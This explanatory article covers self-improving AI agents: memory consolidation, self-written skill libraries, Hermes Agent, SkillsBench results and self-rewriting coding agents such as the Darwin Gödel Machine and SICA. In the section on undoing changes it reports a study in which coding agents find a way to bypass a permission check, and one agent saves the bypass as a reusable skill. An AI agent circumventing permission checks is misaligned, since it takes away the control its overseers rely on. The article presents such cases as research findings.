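# Self-improving AI agents and the point at which an assistant becomes a general personal assistant

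## What tools, agents and self-improvement are

A self-improving AI agent is a computer system that carries out tasks on someone's behalf and, as it works, makes lasting changes to itself that improve how it does later tasks. It may keep notes on what went wrong, write small programs for recurring jobs, rewrite parts of its own software, or produce examples for training the model at its core. AI systems also help build the models that will replace them. A personal assistant that acquires missing skills by itself might eventually handle most of what a person could delegate to a human assistant, without its developer having built in each skill.

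In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good imagined machines designing better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In 1987 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a concrete scheme in which a system generates and evaluates modified descendants of itself. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), who include Schmidhuber, trace this history in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. They suggest that self-improvement has recently become practical because current systems can propose changes in ordinary language, whereas earlier ones had to search for useful changes in low-level code or raw numerical settings.

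### One request, three systems

Suppose someone tells an assistant: "sort out my expenses every month".

A chatbot can do part of this. The person pastes in bank transactions and receipts, and the chatbot returns a table with each item under a heading. The person then checks the table, copies it into the employer's form, notices that a train receipt is missing and looks for it. The next month, the person repeats the process with new transactions and receipts. In this use the chatbot is a tool, meaning software that does a bounded job when asked and leaves a person to decide each next step.

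An agent gets the same request, plus access to the person's email, bank account and expense form. It lists the month's payments, searches the inbox for matching receipts and finds none for the train. Without being told to, it tries the rail company's website, gets an error, changes the format of the booking reference and tries again. Then it fills in the form. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, adjusting to what it observes. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*: a basic chatbot answers from the query, the supplied context and its model's stored knowledge, while an agent acts and uses the resulting observations to decide what to do next. However, the agent in this example will run into the same website error every month.

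At the end of the first month, a self-improving agent saves a short script that fetches rail receipts with the reference in the right format. It also saves a note that this employer files client lunches under "entertainment", because the person corrected it. In the second month, it calls the script and files client lunches under the right heading the first time. The script is a skill, a stored procedure that the agent can call on later tasks.

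All three systems could run on the same foundation model, the large trained neural network at the core of an AI system. The network consists of many simple units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, using examples, but ordinary use of the finished model does not change them. The scaffold (many researchers say "harness") turns the model into a chatbot or an agent. It includes everything around the model that shapes what it does, such as instructions, memory, tools and control code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

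Agent developers also use "tool" for the software that an agent calls, such as a calculator or a browser. The two uses are largely consistent, since the calculator still does a bounded job when asked, but the agent now chooses what to do with the answer instead of a person.

Definitions of an agent vary more than the expenses example suggests. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. The oldest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them, which would include a thermostat. Shavit and colleagues (2023) exclude the thermostat by requiring actions that keep contributing to a goal over an extended period without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel find autonomy in all seven definitions. They define it as the capacity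 to act without step-by-step guidance and treat it as a matter of degree. The lowest level on their scale, a system that can act only as its principal (whoever it works for) dictates, describes the expenses chatbot fairly well.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition. This seems too narrow for assistants, because an expenses agent that asks permission before submitting each form still chooses its own steps. Researchers also disagree about whether a very general assistant is better described as a tool or an agent.

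### An agent as a pair

Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair:

A = (θ, Σ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the weights of the foundation model and Σ (sigma) for the scaffold, which has four parts, Σ = (p, m, T, g). In the expenses case, the prompts, p, would hold standing instructions such as "never submit a claim without a receipt". The memory, m, includes the rules for storing and retrieving information. T is the set of tools (the inbox search, the browser and the new rail script) and the way to call each one. The rest of the control logic is g, for instance a rule that halts the agent before any payment. A foundation model on its own retains nothing between calls, so a continuing agent needs some Σ.

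Self-improvement is a lasting change to a system's weights or scaffold, produced by the system's own activity, that makes it perform better. In a slightly simplified form of the same notation, with t counting versions:

Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁, …, Aₜ; E(Aₜ, Cₜ))

In the formula, the current agent Aₜ works on some tasks Cₜ. This execution, E, produces a signal, such as a record of what happened, a critique, a test result or a proposed edit. The update rule U turns that signal into a lasting change, which produces the next version of the agent. U also takes the earlier versions as input, so it can go back to one of them if a change does harm.

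U can alter either θ or Σ. When U alters θ, the agent improves indirectly, because a separate training procedure adjusts the weights using data from the agent's behaviour. When U alters Σ, the agent makes the change through its own actions. Only changes to θ resemble standard reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards while its available choices stay fixed. Adding a tool or reorganising memory changes what the agent can see and do, and therefore the problem it faces.

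Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, changed first the scaffold and then the weights of a single system. The task was to read the facts of a Chinese criminal case and choose the right charge out of 191. With the weights frozen, repeated edits to the scaffold raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, largely by adding a conventional text classifier, before the gains levelled off. Training the weights then raised accuracy to 70.1%. That last figure is probably inflated, because the training rewards came from running the model's scripts on the same test cases that produced the score. Still, the experiment shows that θ and Σ can be improved separately, and that changing one can bring further gains after changes to the other have stopped helping.

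Hebbar and colleagues' system also makes it unclear what "self" refers to, because the agent being improved ran on one model, gpt-oss-120b, while a different one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read its logs and decided on each change. Zhou and colleagues find such arrangements common enough to classify methods by whether the update comes from the agent, a separate "teacher" or both together. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" only to mean that the process feeds back on itself. Under that definition, it makes sense to treat the agent and its improver as one system. Hebbar and colleagues' system then counts as self-improving, while an assistant that gets better because its developer ships an update does not.

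### Why vanishing notes do not count

While an agent works, it also has a temporary state, which Ren and colleagues call X. This state holds the current plan, the conversation so far and intermediate results. X can strongly influence the next action, but the system normally discards or resets it when the task ends, so they leave it out of the pair and do not treat it as part of the agent.

Suppose that in March the expenses agent writes in its working notes that the rail website accepts booking references only without hyphens. If the note is only in X, it helps for the rest of the March job and then disappears. In April θ and Σ are unchanged, so the agent hits the same error. If the agent instead writes the same sentence to a memory that it consults in April, m changes and therefore so does Σ, which means a different agent begins the April job.

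The boundary is less clear in practice because some tasks can run for weeks. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) treats persistence as a scale, from a single episode to later sessions and later versions of the system.

A lasting change is not always a good one. Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 classification, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts, puts self-modification alone on a separate level, below any kind of improvement. The standard example is a computer virus that keeps altering its own code. A mistaken note about client lunches would also belong on that level. A system needs an evaluator to decide whether a proposed change is an improvement. The evaluator can be a test suite, a reward model (a model trained to score outputs), a user or another AI.

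### Learning, adapting, improving and improving recursively

The field's vocabulary is confusing. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) lists eight terms that begin with "self-", from self-refine to self-verify, and points out that they cover very different ambitions. People use "self-improving" both for a model that rereads its draft and fixes a mistake and for an agent that rewrites its own codebase, though the two have little in common.

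Learning is the broadest notion and means that experience changes later behaviour. A foundation model learns when its developer trains it, but people choose the data and the objective and decide when to stop. Ren and colleagues also classify Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program as learning rather than self-improvement, because its learning algorithm stayed fixed while its play improved. Their formal definition of self-improvement is less strict. It requires only a lasting update that the system produces itself, and Samuel's program would arguably meet it. The looser definition suits assistants better, because many current systems change their memories or skills but not the procedure they use to change them.

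Adapting within a conversation is different. If a user tells a chatbot that client lunches count as entertainment, it will probably file the rest of the month's lunches correctly, even though its weights haven't changed. The correction is in the text that the model reads before each reply, and it affects the replies for as long as it stays there. Researchers call this in-context learning. In the formalism, it is a change in X, and a new conversation starts without the correction.

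Self-improvement requires a change that outlasts the task. Recursive self-improvement also requires that the change make the system better at producing the next improvement. The rail script speeds up expense claims but does not make the agent better at writing its next script. Zhou and colleagues imagine a recursive case, in which an agent's web searches keep failing. The agent examines its logs, finds that they omit the details of each request, and edits its own logging code. The searches still fail, but the agent can see from the new logs that the search tool does not accept a date format, and it fixes the problem in the next round. The logging edit made this fix possible, but an evaluator that kept only changes with an immediate gain in score would have discarded that edit.

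Writers disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. Zhou and colleagues apply the term to any system that modifies itself, keeps the change, and uses the updated version for both later tasks and further changes. This would include an assistant that revises its own skill files. Yampolskiy's strong form requires the improvement mechanism itself to have improved, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, from mid-2026, finds no deployed system that has convincingly reached it. AI companies tend to mean something larger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says that "we are not there yet".

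*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a position between these, in which the loop may include AI agents, people and automated evaluators, as long as the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. A laboratory could then have recursive improvement while its researchers still did part of the work, and it would matter which part. A claim that recursive self-improvement has arrived means little unless it is clear which of these senses is meant.

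### Four paths

An assistant can improve in four ways. It can keep memories and skills, or it can rewrite its own program, and both change Σ. Training on its own output changes θ. AI systems can also help build a new model, which gives a new θ and Σ, but the current assistant stays the same until its developer replaces it.

The speed of self-improvement varies widely. In the methods that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, an update may follow a single step, a triggering event, a finished task or a batch of tasks. Weight updates usually take longer, use more computing power and affect behaviour broadly. For a successor model, the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

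The checks differ at least as much. ACE and A-MEM, two memory methods in Zhou and colleagues' review, use new material without testing whether it helps. Methods that rewrite an agent's program are more likely to test the new version on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks, before keeping it. At Anthropic, where Claude models now write most of the code, people still choose the goals and judge which results to trust. An automated reviewer reads proposed code changes, and human review has become a bottleneck.

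Undoing a change is easy in principle when it sits in a readable file. A change to a model's weights can't be deleted separately, so the remedy is to return to a checkpoint, a saved earlier copy, and lose whatever else the model has learned since. Gong and colleagues describe a complication in which two coding agents find the same way to bypass a permission check. The first uses it once and retains nothing. The second stores it as a skill, earns a high score and reuses it in later work, and a model trained on records of that work may inherit the shortcut. Deleting the skill would then not remove the shortcut from the model. The last column of the table therefore holds only while nothing downstream has copied the change.

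| Path | What changes | How fast | Who or what approves it | How easily undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and skills | Notes and stored procedures in Σ | After a step, an event or a finished task | Often nothing; sometimes a test or the user | Easily: edit or delete the entry |
| Own program | Control code, tools and instructions, potentially all of Σ | After a round of trial runs | Usually a test suite or benchmark score | Fairly easily: restore the previous version |
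| Own weights | θ, and with it behaviour on every task | After a training run | A reward signal or automatic checker, usually one that people set up | Only wholesale: return to a saved checkpoint |
| Successor models | A new model, usually with a new scaffold | Weeks or months for the first stage of training | People at the developer, with AI reviewers helping | The developer can go back to the old model, but cannot recall weights that others have downloaded |

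## Improving by keeping memories and writing new skills

Some consumer assistants already improve by keeping memories and writing new skills. The model's weights stay fixed, while the text it reads before it acts and the scripts it can call change.

### The loop

The expenses agent goes through the whole loop in its first two months:

1. It does the March job and keeps a record of each command, each result and each correction from the user.
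2. After the job, a model (usually the same one) reads the record. It finds that the rail website rejected one request and accepted the next.
3. It extracts a lesson, such as "leave the hyphens out of booking references", or a procedure, such as a script that removes the hyphens and downloads the receipt.
4. It stores the lesson or the script with a short description.
5. In April it compares the new job with the stored descriptions and loads whatever looks relevant.
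6. If the rail company has changed its website and the script fails, the agent works out a new method and revises the script.

Step 3 is harder than it looks because the record shows that the second request worked, but not why. The first request may have failed because of the hyphens, or because the website was down for a minute. If the agent guesses wrong, it saves the wrong explanation to memory just as it would a right one, and reads it again every month.

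### Memory that rewrites itself

ChatGPT's first memory feature, which OpenAI launched in April 2024, worked like a list of notes. It added notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Notes could also go out of date, as that one would by August.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which reads past chats and writes memories from them without the user asking. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, reported the launch of a much improved version on 4 June 2026. The new version also revises its earlier memories, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip, and ChatGPT goes back to recommending restaurants near the user's home. The process produces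 a prose profile of the user, with headings such as work, hobbies and travel.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* gives the scores from OpenAI's tests of three abilities. On questions that required a fact about the user, ChatGPT succeeded 41.5% of the time with the 2024 system, 67.9% with the 2025 system and 82.8% with the new one. Its score for following preferences, such as suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian, rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. On questions where the right answer changes as time passes, its score rose from 52.2% with the 2025 system to 75.1% with the new one.

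These gains are large, though OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself. ChatGPT now knows more about the person it is helping, which improves many answers, but the scores don't show that it has become more skilled at planning a trip. It still gets about one in six of the factual questions wrong.

The evaluator here is mostly the user, who can open a summary page and correct it. But OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may not include everything ChatGPT remembers, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*. A wrong inference that ChatGPT drew from several conversations is much harder for users to notice than a wrong fact they stated themselves, and it can affect every later answer.

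### What repeated rewriting does to a memory

Dreaming is an example of memory consolidation, in which a model condenses many past episodes into a shorter text and keeps updating that text. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that this can make an agent worse at things it could already do.

Zhang and colleagues' clearest experiment used 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a family of tests in which the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without any memory. The researchers then had it write lessons from the correct solutions to those puzzles, updating its notes after each one. After ten rounds, it solved just over half of them. When it instead wrote its lessons in a single pass over all the solutions, it still solved all 19. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the repeated rewriting must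 have caused the drop.

Newer models follow a similar curve. Zhang and colleagues gave four of them full control over their own memory for 400 steps and tested them on unseen puzzles along the way. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 benefited most, rising from 40% to 58%, but it lost more than half of that gain and ended at 48%.

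Zhang and colleagues identify three causes, all of which could arise in the expenses case. An agent may group episodes that don't belong together, for instance by writing one rule for train and hotel receipts. It may drop the condition that made a lesson true, so that "this employer files client lunches under entertainment" becomes "client lunches are entertainment", which may be wrong once the user changes jobs. Or it may see so many near-identical claims that its notes fit only those.

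The simplest remedy is to keep the original records. When agents could choose to keep, delete or condense each record, they mostly kept them and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to condense everything. This can't work forever, because the records keep growing and the model has to read them.

It isn't clear how far these results apply to dreaming. A user's profile consists mainly of facts, which are probably easier to condense than the rules of a puzzle. But OpenAI's scores compare successive versions of its system and don't track one person's profile through years of rewriting, where Zhang and colleagues would expect problems.

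### From Voyager to skill libraries

Besides memories, which store information, an agent can save skills, which store ways of doing things, often with code it can run. The modern version of the idea comes from *Voyager* (2023), in which Wang, Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 play the video game Minecraft without changing its weights. GPT-4 chose a goal, such as making a stone pickaxe, wrote a short program to achieve it, ran the program in the game and used any error messages to fix it. If a separate call to GPT-4 judged that the program had met the goal, the agent saved it in a library, indexed by a description of what it did. For each new goal, the agent retrieved the most similar programs and could call them in the new program, so complicated skills built on simple ones. Voyager collected about three times as many different items as earlier agents.

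Minecraft suits this method because success is easy to check, for example by looking for a pickaxe in the player's inventory. Few of the jobs people give an assistant have such an obvious test.

Most agents now store a skill as a folder of files. One file contains a name, a one-line description and instructions, and the folder may also contain scripts and reference material. The agent sees only the names and descriptions until it loads a skill, which shortens the text the model has to read. People share these folders widely. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports about two million across public repositories and marketplaces, though some appear in more than one place.

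### Why a skill can make a long task more reliable

Suppose that a task takes 40 steps and that each step succeeds 98% of the time. If the steps fail independently of one another, the agent completes the task with probability

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

Now suppose that the agent has a script that does most of the work, so that only 8 steps remain, one of which is calling the script. The probability becomes

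0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85

This assumes the script is as reliable as any other step, but a much less reliable script would still help. The script replaces 33 steps that the agent would complete only about 51% of the time, so any script that works more often than that is an improvement. The agent also has to find the script. If it does so two times in three and otherwise does the 33 steps itself, it succeeds about 72% of the time.

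The calculation assumes that steps fail independently, but in practice failures tend to cluster, because some websites are difficult at every step and others at none. With the same average success rate per step, more than 45% of the long tasks would then succeed, and a shortcut would usually help less. The calculation also ignores that agents notice many of their errors and try again. A script with a mistake in it fails every month until someone fixes it, rather than at random.

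### Hermes Agent

Hermes Agent, developed by the AI lab Nous Research, is an assistant that people run on their own computer or a rented server and talk to through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. It has skill writing built in. According to a copy of its *Skills System* documentation, the agent creates a skill after it has completed a complex task with five or more tool calls, found a way around an error or dead end, been corrected by the user or worked out a non-trivial procedure. When a skill needs changing, it usually patches the faulty lines instead of rewriting the whole file.

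Hermes also runs a background review, described in *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), a study of how self-written skills can make agents less safe. The review starts once Hermes has taken a set number of steps since it last worked on a skill. The reviewing agent can use only the memory and skill tools. It must read a skill before patching it, and it can't change skills that the user has pinned or that came with the program.

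Hermes also tidies its skill library. According to Nous Research, skills become "stale" after 30 days without use and move to an archive after 90. A model then reviews the skills that the agent wrote and decides which to keep, patch, merge or archive. This keeps the library small, but archiving depends partly on how recently the agent used a skill. A skill for an annual tax return would go into the archive about nine months before the user needed it again, unless the user had pinned it.

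The loop does run in practice. *MerchantBench* (2026) tested Hermes with eight models on running an online shop over the long term. Hermes wrote a skill for the shop in 17 of 24 runs, and it later used all but one of the 18 skills it wrote. It wrote one in every run with GPT-5.6 Sol, patching each 7 to 15 times, but never wrote any with Claude Opus 4.8. Some of the skills contained rules that the agent had revised based on evidence, but others were collections of repeated notes, so an agent can write, use and revise skills without those skills being good.

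The evidence for how much memories and new skills help agents is much weaker than the descriptions of how they work. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* page promises an agent that "gets more capable the longer it runs" but gives no measurements. Some online sources claim that Hermes is 40–60% faster on repeated work. *Hermes Learning Loop*, published by Use Apify, compares that claim with its own figure of 66–71%, which comes from one task on one day. According to Glasp, the legal AI company Harvey has reported that its agents completed roughly six times as many tasks after they could carry workarounds from one session to the next. A sixfold rise requires a starting completion rate below 17%, so Harvey's result is weak evidence about an assistant that already works most of the time.

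### Writing tools in the middle of a task

Live-SWE-agent, a research system for fixing software faults, writes its own tools during a task rather than afterwards. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIVE-SWE-AGENT*, started with an agent that could only type commands into a terminal. They told it it could write its own tools, and after each step they prompted it to consider whether a new one would help. In one case it wrote an editing tool that warns when the text to replace isn't there. The standard command reports success even when it changes nothing, which can mislead an agent into thinking it has fixed the fault. While working on a library catalogue, the agent wrote a program to display the catalogue's unusual file format.

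On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the system solved 77.4% with Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 74.2% for the same model without tool writing. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the rate rose from 70.6% to 75.4%. On the harder SWE-Bench Pro, the system solved 45.8%, compared with 43.6% for an agent with hand-designed tools.

Xia and colleagues also tested the parts separately on 50 problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 62% with no tool writing, 64% when the instructions mentioned it once, and 76% with the reminder after each step. The reminder seems to matter, but the 14-point gain over no tool writing is about three times the gain on the full set, and the sample is small, so the true effect is probably smaller. Weak models did badly, with GPT-5-Nano falling from 44% to 14%, often because it got stuck in a loop without understanding what the tools were for.

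Live-SWE-agent discards its tools when a task ends, so under the definition of self-improvement as a lasting change, it adapts within each task but doesn't improve from one task to the next. Xia and colleagues suggest saving the useful tools as skills, which would carry the improvements over to later tasks. The agent would then have to decide which tools were worth keeping.

### Do self-written skills help?

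Li and colleagues built SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks in areas such as finance, science and office work, to measure how much skills help agents. Each task has an automatic test of the result and a set of skills that people wrote without reference to the benchmark. Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, the human-written skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

They then had three of the agents write skills for themselves. One session read the task and wrote the skills without solving it, and a fresh session tried to solve it with only those skills to help. All three agents did worse than they had with no skills at all, by between 8.1 and 11.5 percentage points. (An earlier version of the benchmark had put the loss at just 1.3 points, as *SoK* (2026) reports.)

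Li and colleagues went through some of the runs to find out why. The solving agent often never opened the skills. In other runs, writing the skills used up effort that should have gone into the task. When agents did use their skills, mistakes in the skills carried through to the answer. One skill for measuring vital signs by radar checked its results against limits so loose that implausible readings passed.

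This tests foresight more than learning, because the agents wrote their skills before they had tried the task. An assistant would try the task first and then write the skill. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to that. Its agent tries a task with its current skill, reads the record of the attempt, then writes one or two revised versions and tries those. A separate reviewer, which doesn't see the agent's reasoning, rejects versions that make no substantive change or that the agent never loads. With up to four revised versions per skill, the success rate on 83 SkillsBench tasks reached 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for human-written skills.

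| Study and agent | No skills | Self-written before trying the task | Human-written | Self-revised after trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% | – |
| Li and colleagues: Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% | – |
| Li and colleagues: Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% | – |
| Tao and colleagues: Codex with GPT-6 Luna | 45.5% | 42.9% | 56.4% | 60.7% |

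Other results also suggest that revision substantially improves model-written skills. In *SkillAxe* (2026), a single round of evaluation and revision closed 47% to 67% of the gap between model-written and human-written skills. The agent in *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), which creates, tests and refines its own skills, solved 53.4% of SkillsBench tasks with them, compared with 59.7% with human-written skills.

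Tao and colleagues' procedure for revising skills is itself a skill, and they let the agent revise that too. This raised the success rate by almost five percentage points, from 55.9%. The main change was a stricter standard of evidence. The revised procedure counted a fault as fixed only when a new run showed progress on it, not merely when the skill mentioned it.

All of this depends on having an automatic test. Tao and colleagues say their method suits only areas where a program can score the result reliably. An expenses agent could check automatically whether it had downloaded a receipt, but it might learn only weeks later, if the employer complained, that it had filed a lunch under the wrong heading. Tao and colleagues' method also uses a lot of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), around 8.7 million for each skill.

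### Finding the right skill

In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) found that skills help an agent less when it has to find them and decide which to load. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the SkillsBench tasks with less and less help. It solved 55.4% of the tasks when they supplied the right skills and told it to load them, 51.2% when they left the choice to the agent, and 43.5% when they also mixed in irrelevant skills. When it had to search a collection of about 34,000 skills, it solved 40.1%. That fell to 38.4% when they removed the skills that people had chosen for these tasks, leaving only more general ones. This was just three points better than having no skills. Two weaker models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse under these conditions than they did without skills, apparently because they followed skills that they should have ignored.

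Li and colleagues found that finding the right skill usually wasn't the bottleneck, but their agents only had to choose among skills meant for the task at hand. A personal assistant might have a few dozen skills, many of them about similar things. Adding more can reduce the benefit even when they are all relevant. In SkillsBench, human-written skills raised scores by 18 or 19 points on tasks that had up to three of them, but by only 10 points on tasks that had four or more. Very long skills barely helped.

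Liu and colleagues recovered some of the loss by letting the agent adapt the skills it found to the task before using them. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of tasks for which nobody had written special skills, searching and adapting raised Claude's success rate from 57.7% to 65.5%. The method worked best when the search found reasonably relevant skills.

### Old tasks and new ones

An assistant that remembers how it did a job should do the same job better next time. Ideally it would also get better at jobs it has never seen. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested both by giving agents a stream of 200 grid puzzles of 25 types. Each type came back after a gap in a new version, so agents could reuse a stored method but not a stored answer. Agents incurred penalties for wrong answers and for extra examples. The study measured the share of these penalties that an agent avoided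 by keeping its notes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

With the model GLM-5.3 Flash, an agent that managed its own notes saved 0.12 on puzzle types it had seen before, too little to rule out chance. A much simpler system that stored the examples it had paid for and showed them again saved 0.44. The agent saved 0.74 when instructed to write, check and store one program for each type of puzzle. So the model could write useful skills, but didn't do so reliably until people told it how. Lenton and colleagues also tested Hermes Agent with GPT-6 Luna and found that keeping its memory made no measurable difference on returning puzzles.

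On 100 puzzles of types the agents had never encountered, the notes saved little or nothing, even with the expert instructions. Changing the weights worked better. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, saved 0.29 on the new types after training to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash, though it had the advantage of learning from a stronger model. However, Lenton and colleagues chose puzzles that require no outside knowledge, and much of what a personal assistant stores is outside knowledge, such as which heading an employer uses for lunches or how to enter booking references on a rail website.

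## Agents that rewrite their own program

Adding a skill to an agent does not change its program. The expenses agent can collect scripts for rail, hotel and parking receipts, but the code that controls when it retries a request or asks for permission stays as its developer wrote it. An agent that can write software can also edit that code, including the parts it uses for editing. In the notation A = (θ, Σ), it can change all of Σ while θ stays fixed.

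A bad edit to the program can spoil every job, including the next edit, while a bad skill spoils only one kind of job. The system therefore needs a good way to decide which edits to keep.

### Requiring a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Goedel Machines*, set the strictest possible standard. His Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. It starts with axioms that describe its own code, its hardware, its surroundings and its goal. While one part of the program acts in the world, another searches through possible proofs. The machine switches to a new program once it has proved a statement of this form:

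E[U | switch now] > E[U | keep searching]

U is everything the machine will achieve from now on, measured against its goal, and E is the expected value. The right-hand side includes the chance of finding an even better rewrite later, so a proof shows that switching now is better than waiting, not just that the new program is better than the old one. This is why Schmidhuber could show that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms. A rewrite can replace any part of the program, even the proof searcher.

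The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on self-reference it builds on. In 1931, Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove. This limits the machine in principle, because some rewrites might help even though no proof of this exists, and the machine would never make them.

The practical obstacle is that nobody knows how to write the axioms a proof would need. To prove that retrying every failed web request twice helps, the expenses agent would need axioms about which of the rail website's errors are temporary and how a longer log will affect a model with billions of weights. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) make the same point about coding agents in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. A new testing tool that seems obviously useful may confuse an agent whose model learned to work with a different one.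 They gave up on proof and tested each change instead.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts from one deliberately simple coding agent. In the main experiment this was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools, one for running terminal commands and one that could view or overwrite files only as a whole. This agent is the first entry in an archive. The system then repeats five steps:

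1. It picks a parent from the archive, at random but with a preference for agents that score well and have few working children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 coding tasks. If the child can still edit code, it goes on to 50 more, and the most promising agents get a longer test.
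5. Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The preference in step 1 comes from a weight for each agent:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the agent's score and n is its number of working children. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and already has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets about 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

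Steps 1 and 5 both give weak agents a chance, because an edit that lowers performance at first may make a better edit possible later. This happened in the main experiment, where two ancestors of the final agent scored lower than their parents.

The agent can rewrite only its own code. The rule for picking parents, the archive, the tests and the instructions to o1 stay as the researchers wrote them.

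### What it gained, and from which part

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran the system on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, using the model o3-mini to solve the tasks. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks the system used to compare agents, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Luck probably raised the 50-task score of the highest-scoring agent in a large archive, so the smaller gain is the better estimate. The SWE-bench result also comes from a subset of the benchmark and may be somewhat high for the same reason.

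The agent's changes were sensible. It enabled its editing tool to view particular lines and replace particular strings. The agent also began to attempt a task several times, taking earlier attempts into account, and to have a model choose the best one. But an agent can easily break itself by rewriting its own code, and only about half of the child agents could still edit code.

The SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so testing probably accounted for most of the total.

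Zhang, Hu and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the system barely improved, because one bad edit handicapped everything after it. The fourth row is the most relevant to recursion. In that version, the agents get better at coding, but the original agent still makes all the edits, so the edits don't benefit from the agents' improvement. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. The 11-point difference is the best available estimate of how much the system gained by letting improved agents make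 the edits.

Some of the 11 points may reflect extra spending, because the full system cost more than twice as much to run as the version with a fixed editor, which cost about $10,000. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system gave similar scores, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the ten-point difference there is unlikely to be luck.

### Choosing which agent to build on

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, had built a similar system, SICA, at about the same time. SICA always hands the next edit to the best agent so far. That agent looks through the records of earlier versions, decides what to change and changes it, with no separate model to diagnose its failures. "Best" takes account of cost and speed as well as success:

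U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

Cost and time count only up to those limits, and an agent that runs out of time on a task loses half its score for that task.

SICA's score on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a peak of 53% over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000. The score fluctuated along the way, from 44% in round 12 to 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14. With so few problems, chance alone can easily move a score by seven points, but it can't explain the 36-point rise.

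The starting score was also artificially low because Robeyns and colleagues stopped the agent after five minutes on each problem. They acknowledge that much of the early improvement came from editing files faster. An agent with more time would have started higher and gained less. On mathematics and science questions, SICA hardly improved. The model it used for reasoning, o3-mini, scored 87% and 79% on the two tests by itself, while the agent built around it averaged 76%. Some of the new code may have interrupted the model's reasoning.

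SICA always builds on the best agent, which corresponds to the third row of the table. That approach lowered the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench score by about ten points. SICA's early ideas also influenced its later ones. If it started with a poor idea, such as caching open files, its later ideas tended to be variations on it.

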